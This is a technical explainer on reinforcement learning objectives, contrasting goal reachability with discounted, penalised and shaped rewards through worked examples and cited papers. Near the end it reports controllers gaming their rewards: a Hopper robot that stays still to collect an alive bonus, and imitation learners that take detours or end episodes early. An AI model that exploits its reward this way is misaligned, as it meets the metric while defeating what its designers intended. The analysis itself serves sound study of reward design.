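# Goal-reaching objectives and shaped rewards in reinforcement learning

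## What is the difference between reaching a goal and accumulating reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. The designer of a task commonly defines what counts as doing well in one of two ways. The designer can name a goal, such as a robot's fingertip touching a target, and count each attempt as a success or a failure. Or the designer can assign a number, called the reward, to every step and have the program make the total as large as it can.

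Textbooks usually define goals in terms of rewards. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard introduction, Sutton and Barto (2018) state the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that some reward expresses a given goal, and the reward a designer writes may express a different one.

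### States, actions and traces

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the learner observes a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. The situation then changes and the learner observes a new state. For a robot arm, the state might list joint angles and velocities, and the action might be a torque at each joint. A policy is the rule that picks an action based on the current state. It may be random, giving each action a probability. Control engineers call a policy a controller. One run of a policy produces a trace, which is the sequence of states and actions, and the length of the trace is its number of steps. Much of the literature uses "trajectory" instead of "trace".

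The mathematical model behind this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A single photograph of a moving arm doesn't meet this requirement because it doesn't show how fast the arm is moving.

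A goal set is the set of states that count as success. For the arm, it could be every state with the fingertip inside the target, or only those in which the arm is also nearly still. A trace reaches the goal if any of its states is in the goal set. The reachability probability of a policy is the probability that its trace ever reaches the goal, however long that takes, and its definition doesn't involve adding up a quantity over the trace.

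### Returns and values

Accumulated reward does add up. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards along a trace, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts for γ to the power k of its face value. With γ = 1 there is no discounting and the return is a plain sum. With γ below 1 the return stays finite even on an endless trace, provided the rewards are bounded, and early rewards weigh more than late ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Murphy also offers a second reading of the discount factor, as an assumption that at every step the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending.

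Many tasks are divided into episodes, separate attempts that each end in a terminal state. Formally, a terminal state leads only back to itself and gives zero reward forever, so one formula for the return covers both finite and endless traces. Reaching a terminal state, called termination, is part of the task, whereas a time-out only stops the recording of a trace, often after a fixed number of steps, even though the task would have continued.

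The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from following the policy from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, a recursion called the Bellman equation. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, and every finite MDP with discounting has at least one such policy.

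Reachability classifies each trace as a success or a failure and scores a policy by its probability of success. A return assigns each trace a number, and the policy's score is the expected return. The two scores are equal if the reward is 1 on arrival at the goal and 0 otherwise, arrival ends the episode, and γ = 1, because a successful trace then returns 1 and a failed one returns 0. With a discount or a penalty per step, the expected return also depends on how quickly the policy reaches the goal.

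### How a learner improves its policy

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, works through estimates of Q. In its simplest form the learner keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′. It then changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The step size α sets how much of the gap to close. In each state, the policy takes the action with the largest entry in the table, except on a small fraction ε of steps, when the learner acts at random to explore. This one-step form is slow to update the earlier actions that led to a reward. The first success changes the entry for the last action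 before the goal, a later visit changes the entry before that, and so on. Sutton and Barto report that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the learner keeps updating every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink suitably. This guarantee applies to tables, and Murphy notes that the estimates may diverge when a neural network replaces the table.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and assigns a probability π(a | s, θ) to each action. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, the learner runs a whole episode and then, for each step t, applies

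θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

where Gₜ is the return from step t onwards (in the undiscounted case). The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of repeating the action, and the return sets how far to move. Actions that came before high returns therefore become more likely. A return of zero produces no change at all. On average the update points uphill, so with suitable step sizes the method converges to a local optimum, but single returns are noisy and learning can be slow. Subtracting a baseline, typically an estimate of V(sₜ), from the return leaves the average update unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. Actor-critic methods go further and replace most of the observed return with a learned value estimate, the critic, which lets them update after every step instead of waiting for the episode to end.

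### Three rewards for one arm

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a small simulated robot arm to compare ways of specifying a task. The arm has two joints and moves in a plane, and a target appears at a random place. The learner observes the fingertip's position and velocity and the vector from fingertip to target, and it sets the torque at each joint. The designer wants the arm to reach the target quickly and stay there, and at least three rewards seem like reasonable ways to express that goal.

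The contact reward is 1 at every step when the fingertip is inside the target and 0 otherwise. If every episode lasts a fixed number of steps (1,000 in the experiments), the undiscounted return is the number of steps spent inside the target, so maximizing it means spending as much time there as possible. The objective also depends on when the episode ends. If the first touch ended it, the same reward would only distinguish arms that touch the target from arms that do not.

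The minimum-time reward is −1 at every step until arrival, which ends the episode. There is no discounting, so the return is minus the number of steps taken, and the arm maximizes it by reaching the target as soon as possible. The return depends only on the time taken, not on how the arm moves along the way or what it does after arrival, so an arm trained this way might shoot straight through the target. Vasan and colleagues address this by counting an arrival only if the fingertip is almost at rest, which narrows the set of goal states without changing the reward.

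The distance reward is the negative of the distance between fingertip and target, given at every step of a fixed-length episode. It therefore favours staying as close to the target as possible throughout. A fingertip one millimetre outside the target's edge scores almost the same as one just inside. The version used in the experiments adds a jump at the edge by giving 1 inside the target and the negative distance elsewhere.

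Contact and minimum-time rewards are both sparse. Every step earns the same reward until the fingertip arrives, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild swing. The distance reward is a shaped, or dense, reward, with a different value for almost every position. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want done, not how to do it. A distance term already departs somewhat from this advice because it favours moving directly towards the target.

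A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the three can disagree. The fingertip starts 20 cm from a target of 1 cm radius and moves for eight steps, with no discounting. In the minimum-time column, any touch counts as arrival, and later steps are left out.

| Trace | Distance after each step (cm) | Contact | Minimum-time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swings through the target | 15, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 1 | −4 | −80 |
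| Arrives late and stops | 17, 14, 11, 8, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | −6 | −54 |
| Stops 2 cm short | 15, 10, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | −8 and falling | −40 |

Each reward gives a different trace the highest return, and under the distance reward that trace comes from the arm that never touches the target. An arm that moves at full speed and stops on arrival would have distances of 15, 10, 5, and 0 from then on. Its returns would be 5, −4 and −30, and no other arm does better in any column. Three rewards can therefore have the same best behaviour and still rank the others differently. If inertia or an obstacle rules out that behaviour, the rewards may no longer share a best one.

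### Costs and rewards

Control theory, the older engineering discipline that deals with the same problems, would write the distance reward with the opposite sign, as a cost. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two conventions. A control engineer usually sets a cost that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and minimises its sum, the cost-to-go, while a reinforcement learner maximises reward. If reward is minus cost, value is minus cost-to-go, and both conventions have the same best policy. Control engineers call the environment the "plant".

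Control engineering and reinforcement learning differ more in their priorities than in whether they minimize cost or maximize reward. Control engineers have generally put stability, meaning that the system stays near its target or returns to it, ahead of optimality. They get both in one classical case, where the next state is a linear function of state and action, and the cost is a quadratic penalty on distance from the target and on effort. Under the optimal controller, the cost-to-go (the total remaining cost) then falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. Because it never rises along a trajectory, it also serves as a certificate of stability (a Lyapunov function). In this case, the controller that accumulates the least cost also moves the system toward the target. A hand-written reward for a nonlinear robot does not by itself provide such a certificate.

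### The best policy and the learned policy

The calculation with the arm mixed two questions. The first is which policy is best under an objective, which depends only on the MDP and the reward. The second is which policy a particular learner arrives at with limited data, which also depends on the algorithm, how it explores and what its policy can represent. If a robot keeps missing its target, the best policy under its reward may miss too, or the reward may be faultless and the robot may have had too little experience. These problems have different remedies, and watching the robot does not show which one it needs. An experiment that trains the same arm on several rewards tests the objective and the learner together.

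In practice, learners rarely find the best policy. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that solving the game's Bellman equation exactly would have taken thousands of years on the computers of the time. Strong programs play well anyway, partly because bad decisions in positions that never come up don't affect their results.

An example from Sutton and Barto shows that the learned policy can differ from the best one under what is essentially the minimum-time reward. A learner crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of -1, and a step over the edge gives -100 and sends the learner back to the start. The best policy walks right along the edge. Q-learning finds the values of that policy, but it sometimes falls off during training because one action in ten is random. Sarsa, a related method whose update uses the action the learner actually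 takes next, including random ones, settles on a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward per episode during training. If the share of random actions is gradually reduced to zero, both methods end up with the best policy.

In the second example, the obstacle is how the learner represents its position. A corridor has three squares before the exit, every step gives a reward of −1, and the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped in the middle square. Under this reward, a learner that could tell the squares apart would leave in three steps, but all three look identical to this one. If it must choose one action 90% of the time and act randomly the other 10%, its expected return is below −44 either way. If it may choose any probabilities, the reward is the same but its best expected return rises to about −11.6, which it gets by going right with a probability of about 0.59.

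## Does a goal-reaching controller maximise its chance of success or its speed?

A controller trained to reach a goal may maximise either one, depending on how its objective combines them. Let T be the number of steps a trace takes to enter the goal set, with T = ∞ if it never does. At least five objectives pass for "reach the goal", and each summarises T differently:

- The reachability probability is P(T < ∞), the chance of ever arriving.
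- The expected number of steps is E[T], which the controller minimises. This is the minimum-time reward with its sign reversed.
- Discounted success is E[γ^T]. It corresponds to a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with a discount. A trace that never arrives contributes 0.
- Success before a deadline of H steps is P(T ≤ H).
- Expected cost with a penalty charges 1 for every step, and a trace that enters a dead end pays a further D and stops.

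Strictly, the return weights a reward on step T by γ^(T−1), not γ^T, but the two differ by a factor of γ that is the same for every policy, so the difference doesn't change how policies rank.

In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain outcome, every plan from a given start has a fixed T. The expected number of steps is T, γ^T shrinks with each extra step, and the cost with a penalty is also T for any plan that arrives. The shortest path is therefore best under all three objectives, provided D exceeds its length. It also meets any deadline that some plan can meet, although longer plans may meet it too. Reachability is 1 for every plan that arrives, however many steps it takes.

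This agreement partly explains why different research communities could settle on different objectives. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) observe that work on optimal planning typically uses deterministic models, stops at a goal and minimises cost, while reinforcement learning tends to use random outcomes and maximise discounted reward over an infinite horizon. The objectives can conflict once outcomes are random.

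### A safe route and a risky route

A robot stands at a fork. The safe route takes 10 steps and always reaches the goal. The risky route takes 2 steps, after which the robot is at the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise in a dead end, a pit it can't leave.

| Objective | Safe route | Risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability probability | 1 | 0.9 | Safe |
| Expected number of steps | 10 | Infinite | Safe |
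| Discounted success, γ = 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.812 | Risky |
| Discounted success, γ = 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.882 | Safe |
| Success within 5 steps | 0 | 0.9 | Risky |
| Expected cost, D = 50 | 10 | 7 | Risky |
| Expected cost, D = 100 | 10 | 12 | Safe |

The expected number of steps on the risky route is infinite because one trace in ten never reaches the goal. An experimenter who averaged only the successful runs would get 2 steps and conclude that the risky route was five times as fast.

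In three of the objectives, the best route depends on a number that the designer must choose. With a deadline of 10 steps or more, the safe route is best because it always arrives in time. With a penalty D, the average total of steps and penalty is 2 + 0.1D for the risky route and 10 for the safe one, so the safe route is better only if D is above 80. With a discount factor γ, the routes tie when γ^10 = 0.9γ^2, so γ is the eighth root of 0.9, or about 0.987. Below that value, the robot should take the risky route.

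### Why discounting favours the gamble

Adding a step penalty to a discounted objective does not remove the gamble. Suppose the reward is −1 per step until arrival, discounted by γ. A trace that arrives after T steps has the return

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

by the usual formula for a geometric sum. The formula also covers a trace that never arrives, whose return is −1/(1 − γ). Taking the average over traces gives −(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ). This number rises exactly when discounted success rises, so the two objectives rank all policies identically. At γ = 0.95 the safe route returns −8.0 and the risky one −3.8. At γ = 0.99 the returns are −9.6 and −11.8.

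Without a discount, a robot in the pit incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever, so the total is infinite. With a discount, the total penalty for a trace that never reaches the goal is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A designer who picks γ therefore also sets a finite penalty for failure, perhaps without noticing.

Murphy interprets the discount factor as a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the run is cut off. A run survives T steps with probability γ^T, so discounted success, E[γ^T], is the probability of arriving before a random deadline. That deadline falls on average after 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and after 100 at γ = 0.99. At 0.95, a robot on the safe route has a 40% chance of being cut off before it arrives, which makes a 10% chance of falling into a pit look like the smaller danger. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) also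 describes its discounted problem through a random stopping time, and warns that a small discount factor tends to make that time so early that the target may be hard to reach.

If nothing in the task interrupts the robot, the discount needs some other justification. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, point out that discounting represents interest on investments, and that there is often no such interest, for example on human life. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, write that planners often discount "purely for mathematical convenience". For example, *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies how to reach a target while avoiding hazards, adds a discount because the undiscounted update is not guaranteed to be a contraction. A contraction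 shrinks the gap between any two value estimates each time it is applied, so repeated updates settle on one answer.

### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

For γ near 1, γ^T is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)T. Let p be a policy's probability of success and L the average length of its successful traces. Its discounted success is then approximately

p − (1 − γ)pL

The first term doesn't depend on γ, and the second shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1. Any difference in success probability therefore eventually outweighs any difference in length, and length then matters only between policies that are equally likely to succeed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for tasks with a fixed maximum length and a pass-or-fail reward at the end. A policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1 maximises the probability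 of success and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest successful traces on average. If the controller chooses from a finite set of policies, there is a threshold below 1 above which any optimal policy has these properties.

The threshold depends on the task. At the fork it is 0.987, but if only one robot in a hundred fell into the pit instead of one in ten, it would rise to 0.9987, and a controller trained with γ = 0.99 would take the risky route. As a rule of thumb, 1 − γ has to be smaller than the added chance of failure divided by the number of steps saved. Ayoub and colleagues show that for any finite collection of tasks, some γ below 1 works for all of them, but a designer who doesn't know the failure probabilities can't compute it. No γ below 1 works for all possible tasks, and a later section develops this limit into a theorem about specifications.

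Ayoub and colleagues tested the idea on language models that solve mathematics problems, counting each token of reasoning (a word or piece of a word) as a step. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, discounting cut Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 tokens to 170 while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Llama 3 8B's average fell from 125 tokens to 109, with accuracy near 81% either way. For each model, they tried several discount factors and kept the one that gave the shortest responses while matching the undiscounted run's training accuracy. The result therefore shows that some discount factor shortened responses without hurting accuracy, and that trial and error could find it. For a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

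A γ close to 1 best protects the chance of success, but it can also be the hardest setting to learn with. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that the variance of temporal-difference updates, including the Q-learning update, grows sharply as γ approaches 1, and that training becomes unstable and slow.

### Discounting as optimism about risk

Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied the same problem for robots near steep slopes and staircases, where arriving matters more than travel time. They compared a goal reward, which the robot receives on arrival, with an action penalty, which it receives at every step. Under the undiscounted action penalty, the best plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. With discounting, neither reward guarantees this. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The interaction of representations and planning objectives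 for decision-theoretic planning tasks*, present these results for reinforcement learning as well as planning.

Under an undiscounted step penalty, any plan that might leave the robot stuck forever has an infinite expected total penalty, so it ranks below any plan that is certain to arrive in finite expected time. An undiscounted goal reward also favours plans that are certain to succeed, because its expected return is the probability of reaching the goal, but it doesn't favour faster plans over slower ones. Of these combinations, only the undiscounted step penalty puts certain arrival first and then favours speed.

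Koenig and Liu explain the discounted results through utility theory, the part of decision theory that deals with attitudes to risk. A utility function converts a total reward into the value a decision maker places on it. In the standard classification, set out in *Utility-Based Planning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993), someone with a convex utility function is risk-seeking and would rather gamble than receive the gamble's average for sure, while someone with a concave function is risk-averse and prefers the sure amount. If the total reward is w = −T, discounted success is γ^T = (1/γ)^w, which is convex in w because it is an exponential function with a base above 1. A controller that maximises it therefore acts like a risk-seeker, or is "optimistic in the face of uncertainty", as Koenig and Liu put it.

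The optimism appears even without dead ends. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps and another takes either 1 or 19 with equal probability. Both average 10 steps, but at γ = 0.95 the sure route is worth 0.599 and the uncertain one 0.664, because each extra step of delay reduces the value by less than the step before. A pit is the extreme case of a late arrival. At the fork, with γ = 0.95, the risky route is worth as much as a sure route of 4.1 steps, so the 10% chance of never arriving lowers its value only as much as about two extra steps would. With γ = 0.99, the same chance is equivalent to about ten and a half extra steps.

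Taking risks to finish faster is sometimes right. Koenig and Simmons imagine a robot competing to find a coffee pot as fast as possible. Its designers care only about winning and suspect that rival robots are slightly faster. The robot should take chances, because a reliable average time would probably lose. Taking the same chances would be reckless for a delivery robot that could fall down a staircase.

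*Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026) simulates a similar case in finance, where investors want their wealth to reach a target and discount the time it takes. A parameter k sets how risk-seeking the investor is about timing. A higher k makes the simulated investor more likely to reach the target early, but also more likely not to reach it before the final date. In some situations, though, an investor with a higher k has the better chance of success. A lower k does better when the investor has gains to protect and enough time left.

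The opposite attitude, exponential risk aversion, has a different problem. Liu and Koenig give an example with two actions, each of which reaches the goal with probability ½ at every attempt. One costs 1 per attempt and the other costs 2, so the first is better. Under the risk-averse utility −(½)^w, where w is minus the total cost, the penalty for a run of failures doubles with each unit of cost, while the probability of the run only halves with each attempt. Both actions therefore have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the objective ranks them equally, even though repeating either one is certain to reach the goal.

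An exponential utility can't represent a deadline. Koenig and colleagues describe a deadline as a step function, which is 1 if the total time is within the limit and 0 otherwise. They explain that, among non-linear utilities, only exponential ones let a planner choose the best action from the current state alone. Under a deadline, the best action also depends on the time left. A robot at the fork should take the safe route with ten steps left but the risky one with nine. To learn this, the controller needs the time left as part of its state, which makes the state space larger.

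### When every route can fail

The undiscounted step penalty cannot rank policies if every policy has some chance of never reaching the goal. Every policy then has an infinite expected total penalty, so a policy that succeeds 99% of the time scores the same as one that succeeds 1% of the time.

Planning researchers call the undiscounted problem a stochastic shortest path problem, and they call a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1. The theory normally makes two assumptions, which recent robotics work such as *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) still adopts. At least one proper policy must exist, and every improper policy must have an infinite expected cost from some starting state. The optimal cost J* then satisfies a Bellman equation without a discount:

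J*(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J*(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action, the sum runs over possible next states, and J* is zero at the goal. The assumption about improper policies excludes a dead end in which further steps are free, and a dead end that ends the episode violates it too, with effects that the next section takes up.

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) extended the theory to three situations in which dead ends exist. In the mildest, the controller can avoid them all from its known starting state, as the robot at the fork can. Minimising expected cost still gives the right policy, but value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state, fails to converge because the costs of the dead ends grow without limit. A search that starts from optimistic cost estimates and updates only the states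 its current plan might visit can avoid this problem, because the plan stops going near a dead end as its estimated cost rises.

In the other two situations, every policy has some chance of failing, and the penalty for failure is either finite or infinite. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate a finite penalty with a traveller who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the traveller could miss a connection and therefore the concert. Since failure would waste only the price of the ticket, the traveller should take the regular flight. They illustrate an infinite penalty with a team planning to climb Mount Everest. Every plan carries some risk of death, and the climbers put no finite value on their lives. They should first maximise the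 probability of reaching the top and use cost only to choose between plans with equal probabilities.

#### A finite price

The obvious way to implement a finite price is to charge D when the controller enters a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues found a paradox in this rule. Imagine a state with only one action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε, leads to a dead end otherwise, and costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost of the state is

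ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

which is more than the cost of being in the dead end already. With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the state costs 100.1 and the dead end 100. A controller that minimises cost would rather be in the hopeless state than in the one with a chance of success. Raising D doesn't help, since the difference is always ε.

Their repair lets the controller give up in any state at a cost of D. Formally, it adds an action to each state that leads to the goal with certainty at that cost. The controller gives up once the expected cost of continuing reaches D, so no state has a higher expected cost than a dead end. The new problem has a proper policy and is again an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, which standard algorithms can solve. At the fork, the robot should give up at once if D is below about 2.2, take the risky route if D is between 2.2 and 80, and take the safe route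 if D is higher.

In some settings, penalising failure is equivalent to weighting risk against value. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) considers a learner that maximises ξV − ρ, where V is its value, ρ is its risk of entering an error state, and ξ is a positive weight. If the same discount applies to both terms, this objective has the same optimal policies as maximising value with an added reward of −1/ξ for entering an error state.

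#### An infinite price

For the climbers, the controller solves two problems in sequence. The first, which planners call MAXPROB, ignores cost and finds P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state. This is hard because its Bellman equation can have several solutions. If a controller can circle forever among a few states and can't leave them, the equation holds for any single probability assigned to all of them, and an algorithm that starts with an estimate of 1 never corrects it. Kolobov and colleagues use a method that finds and removes such loops. Ties cause a related problem. Waiting at the fork doesn't reduce the best available chance of success, so it looks as good as setting off, and a controller that always breaks the tie by waiting never reaches the goal.

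The second problem keeps only the actions that achieve P* and looks for the cheapest among them, counting the cost of successful traces only. Kolobov and colleagues do this by replacing each transition probability with

p(s′ | s, a) · P*(s′) / P*(s)

which is the probability of moving to s′ given that the trace eventually succeeds. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with probability 0.5, and the best chances of success from them are 0.8 and 0.4. The overall chance is 0.6, and among successful traces two thirds pass through the better state. Dead ends have P* = 0 and drop out, which leaves an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem.

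Kolobov and colleagues prove that each problem has a threshold above which a finite penalty D gives exactly the same best policies as an infinite one. In the fork example, the threshold is 80. At or below the threshold, the penalty may not identify a reliable policy. In Kolobov and colleagues' example, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so an algorithm may return either.

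The researchers know of no principled way to find the threshold for the penalty D in advance, but guessing worked in their experiments. On 21 benchmark problems from planning competitions, most with unavoidable dead ends, D = 500 always produced a policy that was also optimal for an infinite penalty. Solving the finite version was at least ten times faster, and raising D to 500 million changed the solution time by a factor of at most 1.5. The speed depended on heuristics that recognised most dead ends immediately, and solution times rose by orders of magnitude without them. The researchers chose D after inspecting each problem, which a designer can't easily do for a robot whose failures are still unknown.

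### Setting a limit on failure

One drawback of putting success strictly first is that a controller would accept a million extra steps to raise its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.9001. Another is that its ranking of equally reliable policies depends on which traces are counted. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) contrasts the rule for dead ends with infinite cost, which counts only the cost of successful traces, with a later criterion called minimum cost given maximum probability, which also counts the cost of a failing trace up to the moment when the goal is out of reach. Suppose two policies each succeed 90% of the time. The first always takes 2 steps, whether it succeeds or fails. The second averages 1.5 steps when it succeeds and 50 when it fails. The second has the lower average if only successful traces are counted, but over all traces it averages 6.35 steps, compared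 with 2 for the first.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, argues that policies with the maximum probability of success can be too conservative, and that the link between a penalty D and the resulting failure rate is unclear. Otsubo instead has the designer set an acceptable probability of failure and minimises cost among the policies that stay within it. The best policy may then be random. If the robot at the fork may fail at most 5% of the time, it can choose its route by tossing a coin, which gives it a 5% chance of falling into the pit and an average of 6 steps, compared with 10 for the safe route alone. No value of D makes this policy the only optimal one, because at D = 80 every mixture of the two routes has the same expected cost, and at any other D a single action is best.

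To make the problem solvable, Otsubo replaces the failure probability with a discounted approximation, 1 − E[γ^T]. The discount again makes a late success count partly as a failure. At γ = 0.99 the safe route's approximate failure probability is 0.096, so the route breaks the 5% limit although it never fails. It passes only when γ is raised to about 0.995. Otsubo proves that the approximation never underestimates the failure probability, so any policy that passes the discounted test also respects the true limit. The error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

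## When does a reward make the controller shorten its trace, and when lengthen it?

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c once per step. Without discounting, a trace of T steps whose return was G now returns

G + cT

If all traces have the same length, adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes every return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. If lengths vary, a positive c favours long traces and a negative c favours short ones, and a large enough constant can outweigh everything else in the reward. With a discount factor γ below 1, the added amount is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which still depends on the trace length T.

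Adding a constant c to the reward on every step can change which trace is best because, by convention, a terminal state gives zero reward forever. If the designer also added c on every step after the end, every discounted return would change by c/(1 − γ) and the ranking of traces would stay the same. The effect on trace length therefore depends on how the reward per step compares with the zero that follows termination. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, treat a constant shift as a way to change exploration without changing the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this analysis leaves out terminal states, and that the same shift can change the best policy when episodes terminate.

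### Two benchmarks with opposite signs

The Farama Foundation's versions of two classic test tasks, *Mountain Car* and *Cart Pole*, use constant rewards of opposite sign. In *Mountain Car*, a car starts in a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is so weak that it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. Every step gives −1 and reaching the flag ends the episode, so the shortest trace earns the highest total reward. In *Cart Pole*, a cart moves left and right to balance a hinged pole. Each step gives +1 until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre, which ends the episode, so the total reward grows with the length of the trace.

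The task comes entirely from the sign of the reward and the events that end the episode, since neither reward contains any information about hills or poles. If the signs were swapped, the car would do best by staying in the valley, and the cart by dropping the pole as soon as possible.

Cart Pole also has an optional reward of 0 per step and −1 on the step that ends the episode. Without discounting, a fall after 10 steps and a fall after 400 both give a return of −1. With a discount factor γ below 1, a fall at step T gives a return of −γ^(T−1), so a later fall is better. With this reward, only discounting makes the controller prolong a trace that will end in a fall anyway.

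### Two ways to get the sign wrong

Suppose a walking robot gets +1 per step for staying upright and a bonus B for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, wandering forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. One step from the goal, the robot can step in and collect 1 + B, or turn away and collect 100, so it should step in only if B is above 99. The threshold is the same at any distance, because a robot further away earns the same rewards on its way to that last step whether it then steps in or turns away. With γ = 0.999, B must exceed 999, and without discounting no finite bonus is enough.

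A reward of −1 per step can cause the opposite mistake, in which the controller shortens its trace by failing early. For example, a robot stands beside a drop, 30 steps from the goal, and falling ends the episode on the next step. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns −30 and falling returns −1. If the designer adds a penalty F for the fall, walking has the higher return only if F is above 29. With γ = 0.99, walking returns −26.0 and the threshold drops to about 25.

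This threshold depends on distance. A robot 200 steps from the goal needs an undiscounted penalty above 199. The threshold also depends on skill, because a half-trained robot that takes 80 steps to cover the same distance does better by falling unless F is above 79. F serves the same purpose as the dead-end penalty D in the previous section, and omitting it is the same as setting it to zero.

Designers of walking tasks often add an alive bonus, a fixed positive reward for every step before a fall. If penalties for effort average 0.5 per step, for example, a robot that earns nothing else does better by falling at once, but a bonus above 0.5 makes it better to stay upright. The bonus can also reward standing still. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, to train a simulated one-legged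 robot called Hopper, which earns reward for moving forward as well as an alive bonus. Without discounting, one version of the controller learned to stay in place and collect the bonus, even though hopping forward would have earned more. Its training was unstable, and it had learned to get only the easiest part of the reward.

### Survival and termination bias in learned rewards

The sign of a reward is easier to see when a designer writes it by hand than when a program learns it. In imitation learning, the program learns from an expert's demonstrations, and some methods also learn the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a state and action came from the expert instead of the learner. The learner earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. Two common formulas for the reward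 are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of reward formula can determine whether the learner prolongs or shortens its episodes. In the paper's example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a learner takes a detour, returning from 2 to 1 and then going to 2 again before reaching the goal. For a fully trained discriminator, D is ½ for the move from 1 to 2, ⅔ for the move to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. Under the positive formula, with logarithms to base 10, these moves earn about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06, so the learner earns more by taking the longer route than by copying the expert.

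*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls this survival bias. In its example, an ideal discriminator gives a reward of R for every expert action and zero for any other. An agent one step from the goal receives R once if it finishes. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, its discounted return is γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R for any γ above about 0.618 and about 50R at γ = 0.99. The negative formula has the opposite fault, termination bias, because ending the episode by any means stops the negative rewards.

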